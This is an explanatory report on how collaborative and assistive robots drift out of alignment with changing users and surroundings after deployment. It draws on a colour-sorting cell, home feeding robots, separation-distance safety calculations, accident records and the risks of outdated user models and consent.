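# Keeping collaborative robots aligned with changing users and surroundings after deployment

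## Robots that share tasks with people, and what it means for them to stay aligned

In human-robot collaboration, people and robots work together in the same space towards the same goal. For most of the history of industrial robotics, robots repeated programmed movements behind a fence, and people went in only when the robots had stopped. Collaborative robots work without the fence, holding a part while someone fastens it, passing tools, or fetching things in a hospital or a home. Collaboration differs from merely standing near a machine because the person and the robot share a goal, so the success of each depends on what the other does.

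Many of these robots now contain components that learn from data. *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) uses the term collaborative AI system for a machine that works with people in a shared physical space towards a common goal and relies on machine learning to perceive its surroundings or learn a task from demonstration. A robot that learns from demonstration can take on a new product without new code, but its behaviour becomes statistical. A labelling error that would be a nuisance in a photo album can make a collaborative robot move its arm somewhere the person beside it did not expect.

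### A sorting cell and a robot at home

Adigun and colleagues work with a demonstration cell at the ARENA laboratory of Fraunhofer Italia, a research institute in Bolzano. A robot arm and a human operator sort objects on a conveyor by shape and colour. The robot learns the classes from the operator instead of being programmed with them. While the cell is running, the operator puts an object where it belongs, sensors track the gesture, and the learned component treats that placement as the correct label. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) describes how the operator can also correct the arm's mistakes by gesture. According to Fraunhofer Italia's project page, *CORAL*, the aim is flexible sorting that an operator can teach without a programmer.

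The most detailed account comes from a doctoral dissertation. Rimawi (2025), in *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, studies CORAL in a version that sorts by colour alone, into red, green and blue boxes, and that appears to be the same installation. A camera above the belt captures each object. Software cuts the object out of the background and reduces it to a colour histogram, a tally of how much of each colour it contains, and a classifier turns the histogram into three probabilities, one per box. If the largest of the three reaches a threshold K, the arm places the object. If it does not, the operator does, and the classifier updates itself on that single example. For n classes Rimawi sets the minimum threshold at

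K = 1/n + 0.5 × 10^−(⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1)

which for three boxes is 0.33 + 0.05, or about 0.38. This is a low bar. With three classes the largest probability can never fall below one third, so the arm will act on its own with probabilities of 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. The threshold stops the cell from stalling on near-ties and says little about whether the arm is right. In an earlier experiment, Rimawi and Todescato (2024), in *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, tried 0.33, which left two classes almost tied, and 0.50, which made training take longer, and settled on 0.40.

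The second case is an assistive robot in the home of a person whose abilities change. One precedent is *Independence in the Home* (2023), which followed a man with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) for a week while he used a wearable interface to operate a mobile manipulator, an arm on a moving base. He used it to feed himself, scratch an itch and fetch a drink, and on the second day he played cards with his wife. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports that people have used relatively few such systems repeatedly at home, and that much of the research on combining a user's commands with a robot's own skills took place in laboratories, where failures have less serious consequences.

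A week is too short to show much change in a person, so suppose that a similar robot stays for three years with a woman who has a progressive muscle disease. At first she steers it with her right hand, wants help only with lifting, and insists on feeding herself. Later her hand tires by mid-afternoon, her commands become slower and shakier, and she wants help with meals on some days.

### Policy, user model, training, deployment

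A robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it observes. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, write this as a = π(x), where x is the observation, π the policy and a the action. In the colour-sorting cell, x is the histogram, a is the choice of one of the three boxes or a request to the operator, and π is the classifier together with its threshold. The same definition applies to the home robot, though its policy would be far larger and x would include camera images, the position of the arm and the signals from the woman's hand.

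A user model is the robot's stored estimate of a person's goals, preferences, abilities and habits. The home robot needs a rich one, covering how she likes a cup held, how strong a signal her hand can give and when she eats. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes how robots can refine such models over repeated interactions, and how hard it is to keep a reliable representation of a changing user and world. The sorting cell has hardly any user model. A depth sensor tracks the operator's skeleton and estimates the dimensions of the operator's arm, which lets the cell follow gestures, but the classifier learns only which colour the operator wants in which box. If a new operator arrives with a different rule, the objects look the same as before, so their appearance doesn't lower the classifier's confidence, and the robot arm keeps following the old rule until somebody corrects it.

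Training sets the policy's parameters from data, and deployment puts the trained policy into use with real users. Developers usually finish training before deployment, but in the sorting cell the two overlap because every object the operator handles is also a training example. Nguyen and colleagues usefully distinguish a fast timescale of milliseconds to seconds, in which the robot acts under a fixed policy, from a slow one of hours to months, in which the policy itself may change. In the sorting cell, the policy may change after every object.

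### Three ways to keep the person unhurt

The learned policy does not have a free hand, because protective rules limit how the robot may move near people. Adigun and colleagues take three kinds of collaborative operation from ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots:

- Safety-rated monitored stop. The robot halts before a person enters the shared space, and a monitoring function checks that it stays still until the person has left.
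- Speed and separation monitoring. Person and robot may both move, but the robot slows down or stops before the distance between them falls below a protective minimum.
- Power and force limiting. Contact may happen, and the robot's design and control keep the force of it below the level that would injure.

The sorting cell uses speed and separation monitoring. Camilli and colleagues explain that the controller checks the person's distance from the arm against a safety zone, whose size changes with the arm's motion. A fast arm needs a large zone, which makes close collaboration difficult. In a conventional cell, an engineer can work out the compromise between speed and closeness once. When the robot learns its motions from people, not all of its speeds and paths are known beforehand, so Camilli and colleagues single out this case as particularly hard to assure.

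The protective layer often depends partly on the learned one. Adigun and colleagues point out that in all three kinds of operation, a learned vision component can supply the information on which the controller acts before any collision. Their example is an emergency brake that depends on a neural network recognising the operator. In such a design, poor light can compromise safety as well as cause sorting errors, because the vision component it impairs also triggers the brake.

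### Alignment as something that varies with time

In this report, a collaborative robot is aligned when its behaviour serves the current needs of the people it works with, within limits that keep them safe. Serving the needs a user had at installation is not enough if those needs have changed, and no amount of usefulness makes up for breaking the safety limits.

A little notation makes this easier to handle. Write u₀ for the user and e₀ for the environment for which the developers chose the policy π₀. Write uₜ and eₜ for the user and environment at a later time t. Let V(π, u, e) be the value of policy π for user u in environment e, meaning how well the resulting behaviour serves that person's needs there. Let V*(uₜ, eₜ) be the highest value that any available policy could reach at time t, where "available" means that the robot can carry it out and that it respects the safety limits for this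 person in these surroundings. The misalignment at time t is then

G(t) = V*(uₜ, eₜ) − V(π₀, uₜ, eₜ)

provided that π₀ itself still respects the limits. If it no longer does, the size of the gap is beside the point and the robot should not be running that policy at all. If the developers chose well, G(0) is close to zero. After that the gap can grow without a single parameter of π₀ changing, since drift (any change after deployment that makes the conditions of use differ from those the system was built and tested for) acts on the other terms.

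Under this formula, misalignment is different from bad performance. If the lights over the conveyor fail so completely that no policy could tell red from green, the value of π₀ collapses, but so does the best achievable value, and the gap between them stays small. The cell needs a lamp, and retraining would not help. The opposite can happen with the home robot if a new treatment gives the woman back some of her grip. The robot still feeds her as well as before, completing every meal with no faults logged. But she has always preferred to feed herself, and a policy that steadied her hand would now serve her better, so misalignment has grown even though performance has not changed.

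No sensor measures V directly, so engineers use substitutes. Rimawi and Todescato used the share of the last five objects that the arm had sorted on its own. They let the colour-sorting cell learn until this share was steady, then switched off the lights supporting the camera, which changed only e and left the operator and the task the same. Autonomous sorting fell to zero, then recovered as the cell relearned the colours from the operator. When the lights came back on, the cell failed again and had to relearn, because its classifier had adjusted to the dark. Returning to e₀ was not enough to restore alignment, since the policy in use was no longer π₀.

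This was a single laboratory run of 208 objects with one deliberate disturbance, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how often. The measure also covers only independence from the operator, which is just part of what an operator needs. A cell that sorted every object correctly, but at a pace that wore the operator out, would get a perfect score.

### Why testing the model does not settle the question

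Testing a robot's learned component thoroughly before deployment may not be enough to show that the robot is aligned. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make this argument about language models in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the trained model, S is the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools, interface) and C is the context of use, including who the users are and who oversees the system. In their example, two clinics use an identical model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask first about the patient's history, medication and allergies. The two systems behave differently in a way that matters for patients, but no test of M can detect the difference because M is the same in both.

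They also ran an experiment on 180 transcripts from three models. A prompt designed to help users check the answers raised one model's score on that measure to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged. The prompt's effect therefore depends on the model, so testing the parts separately and adding up the results would not predict the combined effect either.

The paper's structure also applies to robots, though the paper is not about them. In the sorting cell, M is the classifier. S is everything that turns its probabilities into movement: the threshold, the camera mounting, the gripper, the arm's speed and the safety zone. C is the operator, the lighting and the pace of work. If the same classifier runs in one cell with K at 0.38 and in another with K at 0.50, the second cell will hand more objects to the operator, though any accuracy test of the classifier will give both the same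 score. The physical setup can also cause failures, as when a vision component that recognises hands very well in test images misses the operator's left hand because something is blocking the camera's view of it. Adigun and colleagues cite evidence that testing a learned component in isolation uncovers fewer safety violations than testing the whole system in operation. That evidence comes from self-driving cars, so the size of the difference may not transfer to robot arms, but the reason for it does, because in both cases the effect of an error depends on what the machine does next.

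The argument of Vishwarupe and colleagues holds only where S and C vary, and a factory can keep much fixed, with constant lighting, trained operators and a known set of parts. A model test is therefore more informative there than in a home. Developers can also test the complete system across a wide range of users and surroundings. Both approaches are sensible, and they produce a set of validated conditions, meaning the users, tasks and surroundings for which there is evidence that the system is safe and useful. That evidence applies only while those conditions last. Even a perfect test of the whole system on the first day measures only V(π₀, u₀, e₀), and u₀ will soon stop describing the woman with the muscle disease.

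Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey that most humanoid systems remain static after deployment. Developers train a policy offline for a predefined objective and then freeze it, while tasks, surroundings and the robot's own body keep changing. They argue in general terms that such a policy may work well at first but become increasingly suboptimal, and they don't measure how fast this happens. Their claim is about humanoids, but other robots also use the kinds of models they describe, such as reinforcement learning and models that turn images and instructions into actions, so frozen policies are likely to be common elsewhere.

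The sorting cell is an exception because its classifier is not frozen. Freezing has a practical advantage, since people work beside the same policy that somebody tested. The sorting cell's classifier changes every time the operator places an object, so an accuracy figure measured in the morning may not apply to the classifier in use that afternoon.

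## What changes after deployment

Conditions change after a robot is deployed, whether or not its policy is frozen. Nguyen and colleagues sort these changes into four drivers. The world changes as new objects and tasks appear and users' needs change. The robot changes as sensors drift, parts wear and technicians replace them. Knowledge changes, so the robot's general models of language and objects become outdated. Finally, the intelligence required of the robot changes, because working independently for years takes new skills and the ability to correct mistakes.

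The survey is about humanoids, and its list of drivers fits collaborative robots less well. It groups users' needs with new objects as changes in the world, but a person working with a robot can change within seconds and often changes because of the robot. The last two drivers are closer to demands that long deployment places on the robot than to changes in the conditions of use. For a collaborative robot, drift comes mainly from the person, the surroundings and the robot's own body.

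### From seconds to years

Many of the concrete cases come from two studies of feeding robots. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues put a robot arm in the home of a man with quadriplegia, who fed himself ten meals with it over five days. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who need help with eating what they would want from such a robot. They then tested their own system in the homes of two of these people, who were also co-authors. The timescales in the table are rough orders of magnitude, not measurements.

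| What changes | A case | Usual timescale | Where the case comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, in mid-task | Conversation draws the diner in while the fork is on its way, and the bite is no longer welcome | Seconds | Nanavati and colleagues |
| Fatigue and attention | People want to control the feeding robot differently as their energy varies | Hours | Jenamani and colleagues |
| Preferences and routines | A man who wanted to eat while working decides that a meal deserves his attention | Days to months | Nanavati and colleagues |
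| Skill, recovery, ageing, illness | An ability that a person relies on now fades as a disease progresses | Weeks to years | Jenamani and colleagues |
| Trust | An operator who used to check every placement by the arm now checks only a few | Days to months, or at once after a bad failure | Invented example |
| The partner | A different operator, with different attitudes, takes over the cell | From one shift to the next | Adigun and colleagues |
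| Objects, layout, lighting, pace of work | A conveyor belt runs at 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.1 | Seconds to months | Adigun and colleagues |
| The robot's parts | Damage in transit shifts a camera | Sudden for damage or replacement, months to years for wear | Nanavati and colleagues |

A change of mind during a meal need not count as drift. If the developers tested the robot with diners who turn away from the fork, turning away is among the validated conditions and the existing policy can handle it. But a disease that advances over several years will probably take the person outside the range of abilities the developers tested. One participant told Jenamani and colleagues that "you might want to keep updating the robot with the progression of the disease."

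Fast and slow changes can also look alike. If the signal from the home user's hand is weak at four in the afternoon, she may be tired, or her muscle disease may have advanced. A single reading can't distinguish the two, but readings at the same hour over several weeks might.

A change of user is more abrupt. Nanavati and colleagues had worked closely with one man since 2021 and planned the first multi-day trial for his home, but he died some months before it. A friend of his took over his role, and the trial took place in the friend's home. Both men had quadriplegia from a spinal cord injury, but people with the same diagnosis can still have different furniture, caregivers and habits.

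People also disagree about what a robot should do in the same situation. In *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026), 444 people gave 9,238 ratings of how appropriate actions such as vacuuming or carrying drinks would be in simulated living rooms. Several models predicted the ratings better when given a learned profile of each rater, so at least some of the disagreement is systematic. Each scene had about three ratings, and people who live with a robot may disagree more or less than people judging simulated scenes.

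### Inputs, right answers and consequences

Knowing where a change came from is not enough to choose a repair. It also matters which relationship the change has broken. Let x be the robot's input, y the right answer for that input, a the robot's action and x′ what the robot observes next. Then three things can shift:

- p(x), how often each kind of input occurs;
- p(y | x), which answer is right for a given input;
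- p(x′ | x, a), what follows when the robot takes a given action.

Nguyen and colleagues list changes in observations, tasks and dynamics. These correspond roughly to what machine-learning researchers usually call covariate shift, concept shift and a shift in dynamics.

When the lighting over a sorting cell changes, so do the classifier's inputs. A red object still belongs in the red box, but its colour histogram is now darker than the ones the classifier learned from. Either someone restores the light or the classifier is retrained to recognise red in the dark, using the operator's ordinary placements as correct labels. In the experiment by Rimawi, Todescato and colleagues, the operator had to handle 44 of the 82 objects in the disrupted period after the lights went off, work that restoring the light would have avoided.

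If the lighting stays constant but the operator starts sorting by size instead of colour, the images are the same as before, but the right box for each has changed. A new lamp won't help, and adding more of the old data will make the sorting worse because those examples are labelled by the old rule. The system has to get the new rule from the operator and discard the old labels or give them less weight. Retraining will still fail if the software scales each histogram to proportions, because a large red block and a small one then give the classifier the same input. An engineer would first have to add a measurement of size.

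A worn gripper changes the result of the robot's actions. The classifier still picks the right box, but the object slips out of the fingers on the way there. Retraining the classifier would not help because its output is already correct. The problem can be fixed with new gripper pads, or with a controller that grips harder or moves more slowly.

Damage to a marker that a robot relies on can spoil its input. In a home study by Jenamani and colleagues, the robot located a mug by a printed marker on its handle, but the marker was damaged in transit. At the first meal, the robot picked up the mug in only three of seven attempts. After the researchers replaced the marker, it succeeded in all twelve attempts at later meals.

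Nanavati and colleagues' robot was also damaged in transit, at a screw hole in the camera's housing, which left the camera at a slightly different angle. The distance from plate to camera varied by around 10 centimetres between meals, so an angular error of 0.05 radians could put the fork 100 mm × 0.05 = 5 mm off centre, enough to make food roll away. The camera's images were still clear, but the same image and command now led the fork to a different place, so this is the same kind of fault as the worn gripper, even though the damaged part was a sensor. The user worked around it by letting the robot bring the fork above the food, then pausing it and steering the rest of the way himself. Reflections from his forehead also caused false face detections, a problem with the inputs, so he had a caregiver put a cap on his head.

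The three kinds of change can overlap in practice. In dim light, a red object may produce the histogram that a dark blue one used to, so the right answer for that histogram changes too. A progressive muscle disease can cause all three kinds of change. The signals from the woman's hand become shakier, she wants help with different things, and a cup held where she could once reach it is now too far away.

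### People adjust to the robot

So far the changes have come from outside the system, but some drift comes from the system itself. Rimawi provides an unintended illustration in a risk assessment of the sorting cell, which records what each component depends on. The classifier depends on the skeleton tracker, the skeleton tracker depends on the human, and the human depends on the classifier. In the notation used earlier, with Dₜ for the data that the person produces while working with policy πₜ,

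uₜ₊₁ = f(uₜ, πₜ) and πₜ₊₁ = g(πₜ, Dₜ).

A user changes partly in response to the robot's behaviour. This changes the data the robot learns from, which in turn changes its policy. The user can therefore change gradually even when nothing outside the collaboration has changed.

Adigun and colleagues warn that some of a learned component's inputs can become more or less relevant as people come to rely on its decisions. In the sorting cell, the classifier learns only from objects that the operator places or corrects. An operator who trusts the arm may stop watching it and leave its mistakes uncorrected. The measure of autonomous sorting counts each uncorrected placement as a success, so the cell's score can rise because the operator is paying less attention. This is an inference from the cell's design, and the published experiments don't measure it.

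A similar loop could form around the feeding robot of Nanavati and colleagues, which learns online which of seven ways of skewering suits each food. One caregiver said they needed to choose foods the robot could pick up. After it failed with her courgettes, she thought the results would improve once she had prepared several meals with it. The user expected to keep the robot for foods like pizza and not use it for ramen. If these habits lasted, the robot would collect plenty of data on pizza and none on ramen, and its success rate would rise partly because people had stopped giving it difficult food. Five days was too short to see whether this happens.

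Users can also reduce misalignment by adjusting their own behavior, without any change to the policy. One user of FEAST, who has multiple sclerosis, found that the default detector responded only to a very wide-open mouth. This let the user talk without accidentally signaling for the fork, so they kept the setting for social meals. A later update that made the detector more sensitive would have disrupted this habit.

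A robot's behaviour can become less useful as users grow familiar with it. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises*, a qualitative study from 2022, one participant understood the exercises better as the sessions went on. Another learned to predict what the robot would do, and so felt better prepared but reflected less.

When a robot adapts to its users, they can react to the change in turn. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) summarises research on large displays, virtual reality and other interactive technologies, in which novelty effects were strongest just after people first encountered the technology or just after it was modified. If the same is true of robots, the days after an update are a bad time to judge whether users like it. At the extreme, a robot that learns from people's reactions could influence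 what they want instead of helping them get it.

### What field studies have measured

The feeding studies show most closely how much conditions vary in a home, though they cover very few people. Before the home trial, Nanavati and colleagues had six users, including the man in that trial, eat one meal each in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. The robot brought the fork to a usable position in 94% of attempts for one user and in every attempt for the others. At home, it did this on its own in at least 80% of attempts in only six of the ten meals, and it picked up at least 80% of bites on its own in only five.

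The home was a harder setting than the campus. The man could not sit up on consecutive days, so he alternated between bed and wheelchair, and the position of the plate, the tilt of the bed and the lighting changed too. A laptop and a mouth-operated joystick left the arm so little room that he compared its movements to threading a needle. He began every meal by checking the robot's saved positions against the new arrangement. The home and campus meals are only loosely comparable, because the researchers had not introduced users to customisation or manual steering on campus. But they show that a system that works well in tidy surroundings can lose much of its autonomy in a home, and that a user with enough control can still finish his meals.

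His goals also changed within a single working week. He had hoped to eat while working but couldn't, because the robot needed his attention and he could not dictate while chewing. By the end of the trial, he thought eating was worth the attention. It is hard to tell whether he had found a better routine or accepted the robot's limits.

The two users in the home trial by Jenamani and colleagues changed mainly by learning. Each had one introductory meal and then three evaluation meals over the following four days. The user with multiple sclerosis asked the researchers eight questions at the first evaluation meal, then one, then two. The other, who has a spinal cord injury, asked six, then two, then one. Reported mental workload generally fell too, except at one social meal where the user had set the robot to continue automatically after 100 seconds and kept watching the countdown. Since the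 setting changed from meal to meal, these declines can't be attributed to practice alone.

A five-day study is too short to show the effects of a progressive illness. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) includes a longer evaluation, but in it the paper's first author used the robot during its development. When a developer keeps altering a robot while using it, changes in the user are difficult to separate from changes in the robot.

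The best-known change with household robots meant for company or learning is that people stop using them. *Robots in Family Routines* (2024), drawing on earlier studies, reports that use generally starts to fall after a few weeks and often stops completely within six months. Users said they were disappointed with what the robots could do and saw little practical benefit. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) describes in more detail one family that the researchers considered fairly representative. The family used the robot less overall as the novelty wore off, but their use of the core activities fell less than their use of jokes and dances. Other families broadly agreed that they had dropped the "fun" features quickly.

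People may use a robot less after the first few weeks because it served them poorly from the start and the novelty has worn off, not because their needs have changed. In that case, early usage figures were a poor measure of the misalignment. Developers who train a user model on the first two weeks of data risk modelling a family's curiosity about a new object instead of its lasting needs.

Many studies are too short to show whether engagement lasts. *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement with an In-Home Learning Companion Robot* (2022) followed children with a reading robot for four weeks, which is about when engagement typically begins to decline. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) ran for 56 days with autistic children who already had a commercial robot at home. Some families kept using the robot and others put it away, but it supplied no usage data, so the researchers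 relied on guardians' accounts of how often the children used it and for what.

Even accurate usage data can hide changes in individual behavior if it pools different people. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) points out that most studies in public places look at isolated encounters or combine interactions across users, and that few follow the same individuals over repeated visits. If ten people visit a robot equally often, and then five stop coming while the other five double their visits, the total stays the same even though all ten have changed their behavior.

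Evidence on trust is especially thin. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* set out to track how much blind people delegate to a navigation robot over three sessions in three weeks. Three weeks is short when someone might use such a robot for years, but most evaluations of navigation assistance last only a few hours. The evidence is not yet firmer for newer robots that use language models. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of these robots and found that the research is largely exploratory and that results are hard to compare because set-ups and measures vary so much.

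Teams also need to observe a robot over a long period to detect its gradual deterioration. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends planning from the outset to log missed docking attempts, network failures, clock drift and recovery times. These records would help distinguish people who have lost interest in a robot from those who have stopped using it because it keeps failing.

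The factory evidence is weaker still for changes in people. Adigun and colleagues write that information about human behaviour is substantially lacking even for simple applications, especially before production starts. The measurements from the sorting cell come from a laboratory and a simulator, and Rimawi deliberately considered only disturbances from outside, such as failed lights or tampered images. The work included more than 800 simulated experiments for each decision-making method it compared, but the simulator used stored correct labels in place of the operator. The simulations therefore did not test what happens when an operator gets tired, changes the sorting rule or stops checking the arm.

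## What goes wrong when the system is not updated

If nobody updates a robot after conditions change, the worst outcome is an injury. In the sorting cell, for example, a lamp over the conveyor could fade and cause the classifier to confuse blue objects with red ones. The arm might then swing towards the red box when the operator expects it to go to the blue one, and hit the operator's hand. Adigun and colleagues describe a similar sequence in which poor online training makes the classifier unreliable, the arm moves unexpectedly, and the contact injures the operator.

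The protective layer should slow or stop the arm before an unexpected movement hurts anyone. But dim light can impair both the classifier and a camera that detects the operator, which makes the two more likely to fail together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the arm moves unexpectedly in one cycle out of 100 and the detector misses the operator in one out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, they coincide in one cycle out of 100,000. If both happen only in dim light, and the light is dim for a tenth of the time, they coincide in one out of 10,000, which is ten times as often as an engineer would estimate by multiplying the two failure rates.

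Many other changes can start the same sequence. Adigun and colleagues list the contrast between the operator and the background among the conditions that affect detection, so new grey overalls in front of a grey wall might be enough to start it. In their simulations, a faster conveyor belt also brought the arm and the operator too close together. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds changes in friction, payload and calibration, as well as dirt on sensors, network delay and worn actuators.

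### How far away the robot has to stay

Under speed and separation monitoring, the person's safety depends on the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes the definition from the standard, which is the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. The formula comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. With constant speeds, and with the terms as *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) defines them, it is

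Sₚ = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

Here vₕ is the person's speed, Tᵣ the time the system takes to react, Tₛ the time the robot then takes to stop, vᵣ the robot's speed and Sₛ the distance it covers while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor registers it, and Zₕ and Zᵣ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. The person keeps walking until the robot stops, so the formula multiplies vₕ by Tᵣ + Tₛ. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 metres per second, a walking pace. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives 2.0 metres per second for distances below half a metre.

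The table shows the formula applied to a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second, with the last three terms totalling 0.2 metres. The first column of figures describes the cell as installed. In the second, poor lighting has delayed detection of the person. In the third, the lighting is fine, but a heavier gripper makes the arm slower to stop.

| | As installed | Late detection | Heavier gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
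| Reaction time | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |
| Person's movement | 0.64 m | 0.96 m | 0.80 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required distance | 1.09 m | 1.61 m | 1.30 m |

A robot still set to 1.09 metres is unsafe in both changed cells. Late detection has the larger effect because the person and robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second until braking starts, so each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the separation needed.

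The margins are too small to cover the difference. Suppose the arm runs at full speed until the person is 1.09 metres away, and the two are heading straight for each other. In the 0.3 seconds before braking starts, the gap shrinks by 0.78 metres, to 0.31. The arm then slows steadily, but it is still moving at about 0.57 metres per second when the person reaches it 0.13 seconds later. With the original reaction time, the arm would have stopped with 20 centimetres to spare.

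Missed detections can easily add 0.2 seconds to a robot's reaction time. Bricher and Müller measured how long a camera-based system took to register a signal and slow the robot, including the time to capture an image, run the detection algorithm, calculate distances and adjust the speed. The delays were longest when the signal appeared just after the camera had captured an image, because the system then had to repeat most of those steps. Missed detections also lengthen the delay. If each image takes 0.1 seconds to process and dim light makes the detector miss a person in two consecutive images, the reaction time rises from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Functional-safety standards require the calculation to use the worst-case reaction time, but Bricher and Müller measured each algorithm for only 300 seconds, which is too short to include the delays that a failing lamp will cause a year later. They present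 their system as a feasibility study, not as a certified safety system.

Slow detection increases the required distance most for fast robots. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a required distance of 0.236 metres, excluding sensor-dependent terms, for an arm that moves at 5 metres per second, with a controller that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops the arm in 100. If detection took an extra 0.2 seconds, the distance would grow by 1.32 metres, to more than six times the original value.

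The design of the cell can reduce the danger. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the outer boundary to zero at the inner one, so the robot is already slow when a person gets close. Because a laser scanner supplies its own light, it depends much less on the surrounding lighting than a camera does. However, it can't compensate for a heavier gripper, and its fields still follow the layout the engineers planned for. The paper's method therefore tracks where people actually stand over time and uses the results to propose new fields.

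A humanoid's stopping time is hard to determine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that it depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride, and that the robot can walk towards the boundary meant to protect people. The paper bases its safety distance on the longest stop measured and doesn't call the result certified. If worn joints later made the robot slower to stop, that distance would be out of date too.

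Ordinary safeguards can miss this kind of failure because nothing in the software has changed. ISO's revised standard for industrial robot cells, ISO 10218-2 (2025), now has a binding annex on separation distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision also requires checksums for safety settings. A checksum can show that someone has changed the 1.09 in the settings file, but not that 1.09 has become too short. Similarly, Yang and colleagues point out that an alarm that compares the measured distance with the original design value stays silent if the robot's braking or sensing has deteriorated, because the person never crosses the old limit.

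None of this necessarily requires a new policy. The engineer in the dim cell can replace the lamp or extend the distance to 1.61 metres. If there is no room for that, the engineer can slow the arm to about 0.48 metres per second. With the same braking force, this brings the required distance back to 1.09 metres even with the slower reaction.

### What accident records can and cannot show

The calculation shows that drift can make a robot dangerous, but it is much harder to establish whether drift has injured anyone. Yang and colleagues describe several recent cases. In July 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid lost control and damaged equipment during testing, reportedly because of a malfunction. A former safety engineer at Figure AI, a robotics company, alleged in a lawsuit that the company's humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. A self-driving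 taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street after its software misinterpreted the situation and pulled over instead of staying where it was.

None of these cases can be attributed to drift. The lawsuit concerns how hard a robot could hit someone, not an actual accident. The humanoid was being tested, and the reports of a malfunction don't connect it with any change since an earlier test. The taxi comes closest, since its software misread what was in front of it. But tests can miss a situation because it is rare, even if nothing has changed since deployment. Better testing before launch might have caught that problem, whereas drift can cause failures even after perfect testing.

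Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after AI-controlled robots were introduced. This increase isn't evidence of drift, because new robots bring new hazards from the first day and may also change how fast people work. Stronger evidence would be a rise in injuries in cells whose conditions had changed, but not in similar cells whose conditions hadn't. Perlo and colleagues do warn that accidents become more likely if a robot's surroundings don't closely match its training data, but they support this warning with argument rather than accident counts.

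Older records are no more helpful. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 by searching a database of fatal work injuries for keywords. Such a search can't show whether the lighting, the gripper or the work had changed since the program was last checked. To identify drift as the cause, an investigator would need to know the conditions for which the cell was validated, the conditions on the day of the accident and the exact software version. Without all three, an accident caused by drift looks like a malfunction or operator carelessness.

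The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that drift is harmless. It also means that nobody can say how often drift injures people or what share of robot accidents it causes.

### Help that no longer fits the person

An outdated user model can harm someone without a collision. The evidence for this is mostly argument. *Responsible Personalisation* names loss of autonomy and biased user models among the main risks. It draws on the literature and a series of workshops, including debates among sixteen experts, but doesn't measure how often the harms occur. Still, the arguments are easy to check against a particular case, such as that of the woman with the muscle disease and her home robot.

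The robot may keep giving a user help that she no longer wants, for instance by feeding her after a treatment has restored some of her grip. She may not complain. *Responsible Personalisation* cites healthcare research in which people trusted a physical robot more than a tablet and were more willing to follow its instructions. It also cites a longer study in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. A user's compliance therefore does not necessarily mean that she still wants the help.

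The opposite mistake is to withhold help she now needs. Suppose that in the first year she asked the robot to leave her cup on the table because she liked to reach for it herself. Two years later she can no longer reach it, and a robot that follows her old preference leaves her thirsty. The preference was accurate when the robot stored it, but it depended on her being able to reach the cup.

Consent can go out of date in the same way. She allowed the robot to bring a spoon to her mouth without asking each time, when she could still push the arm away. Once she is too weak to do that, the same permission means something different, because she gave it when she could easily refuse. The original consent also doesn't cover newcomers, such as a live-in carer who arrives in the second year and never agreed to the robot's cameras. Perlo and colleagues warn that mobile robots can collect data about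 people without their informed consent.

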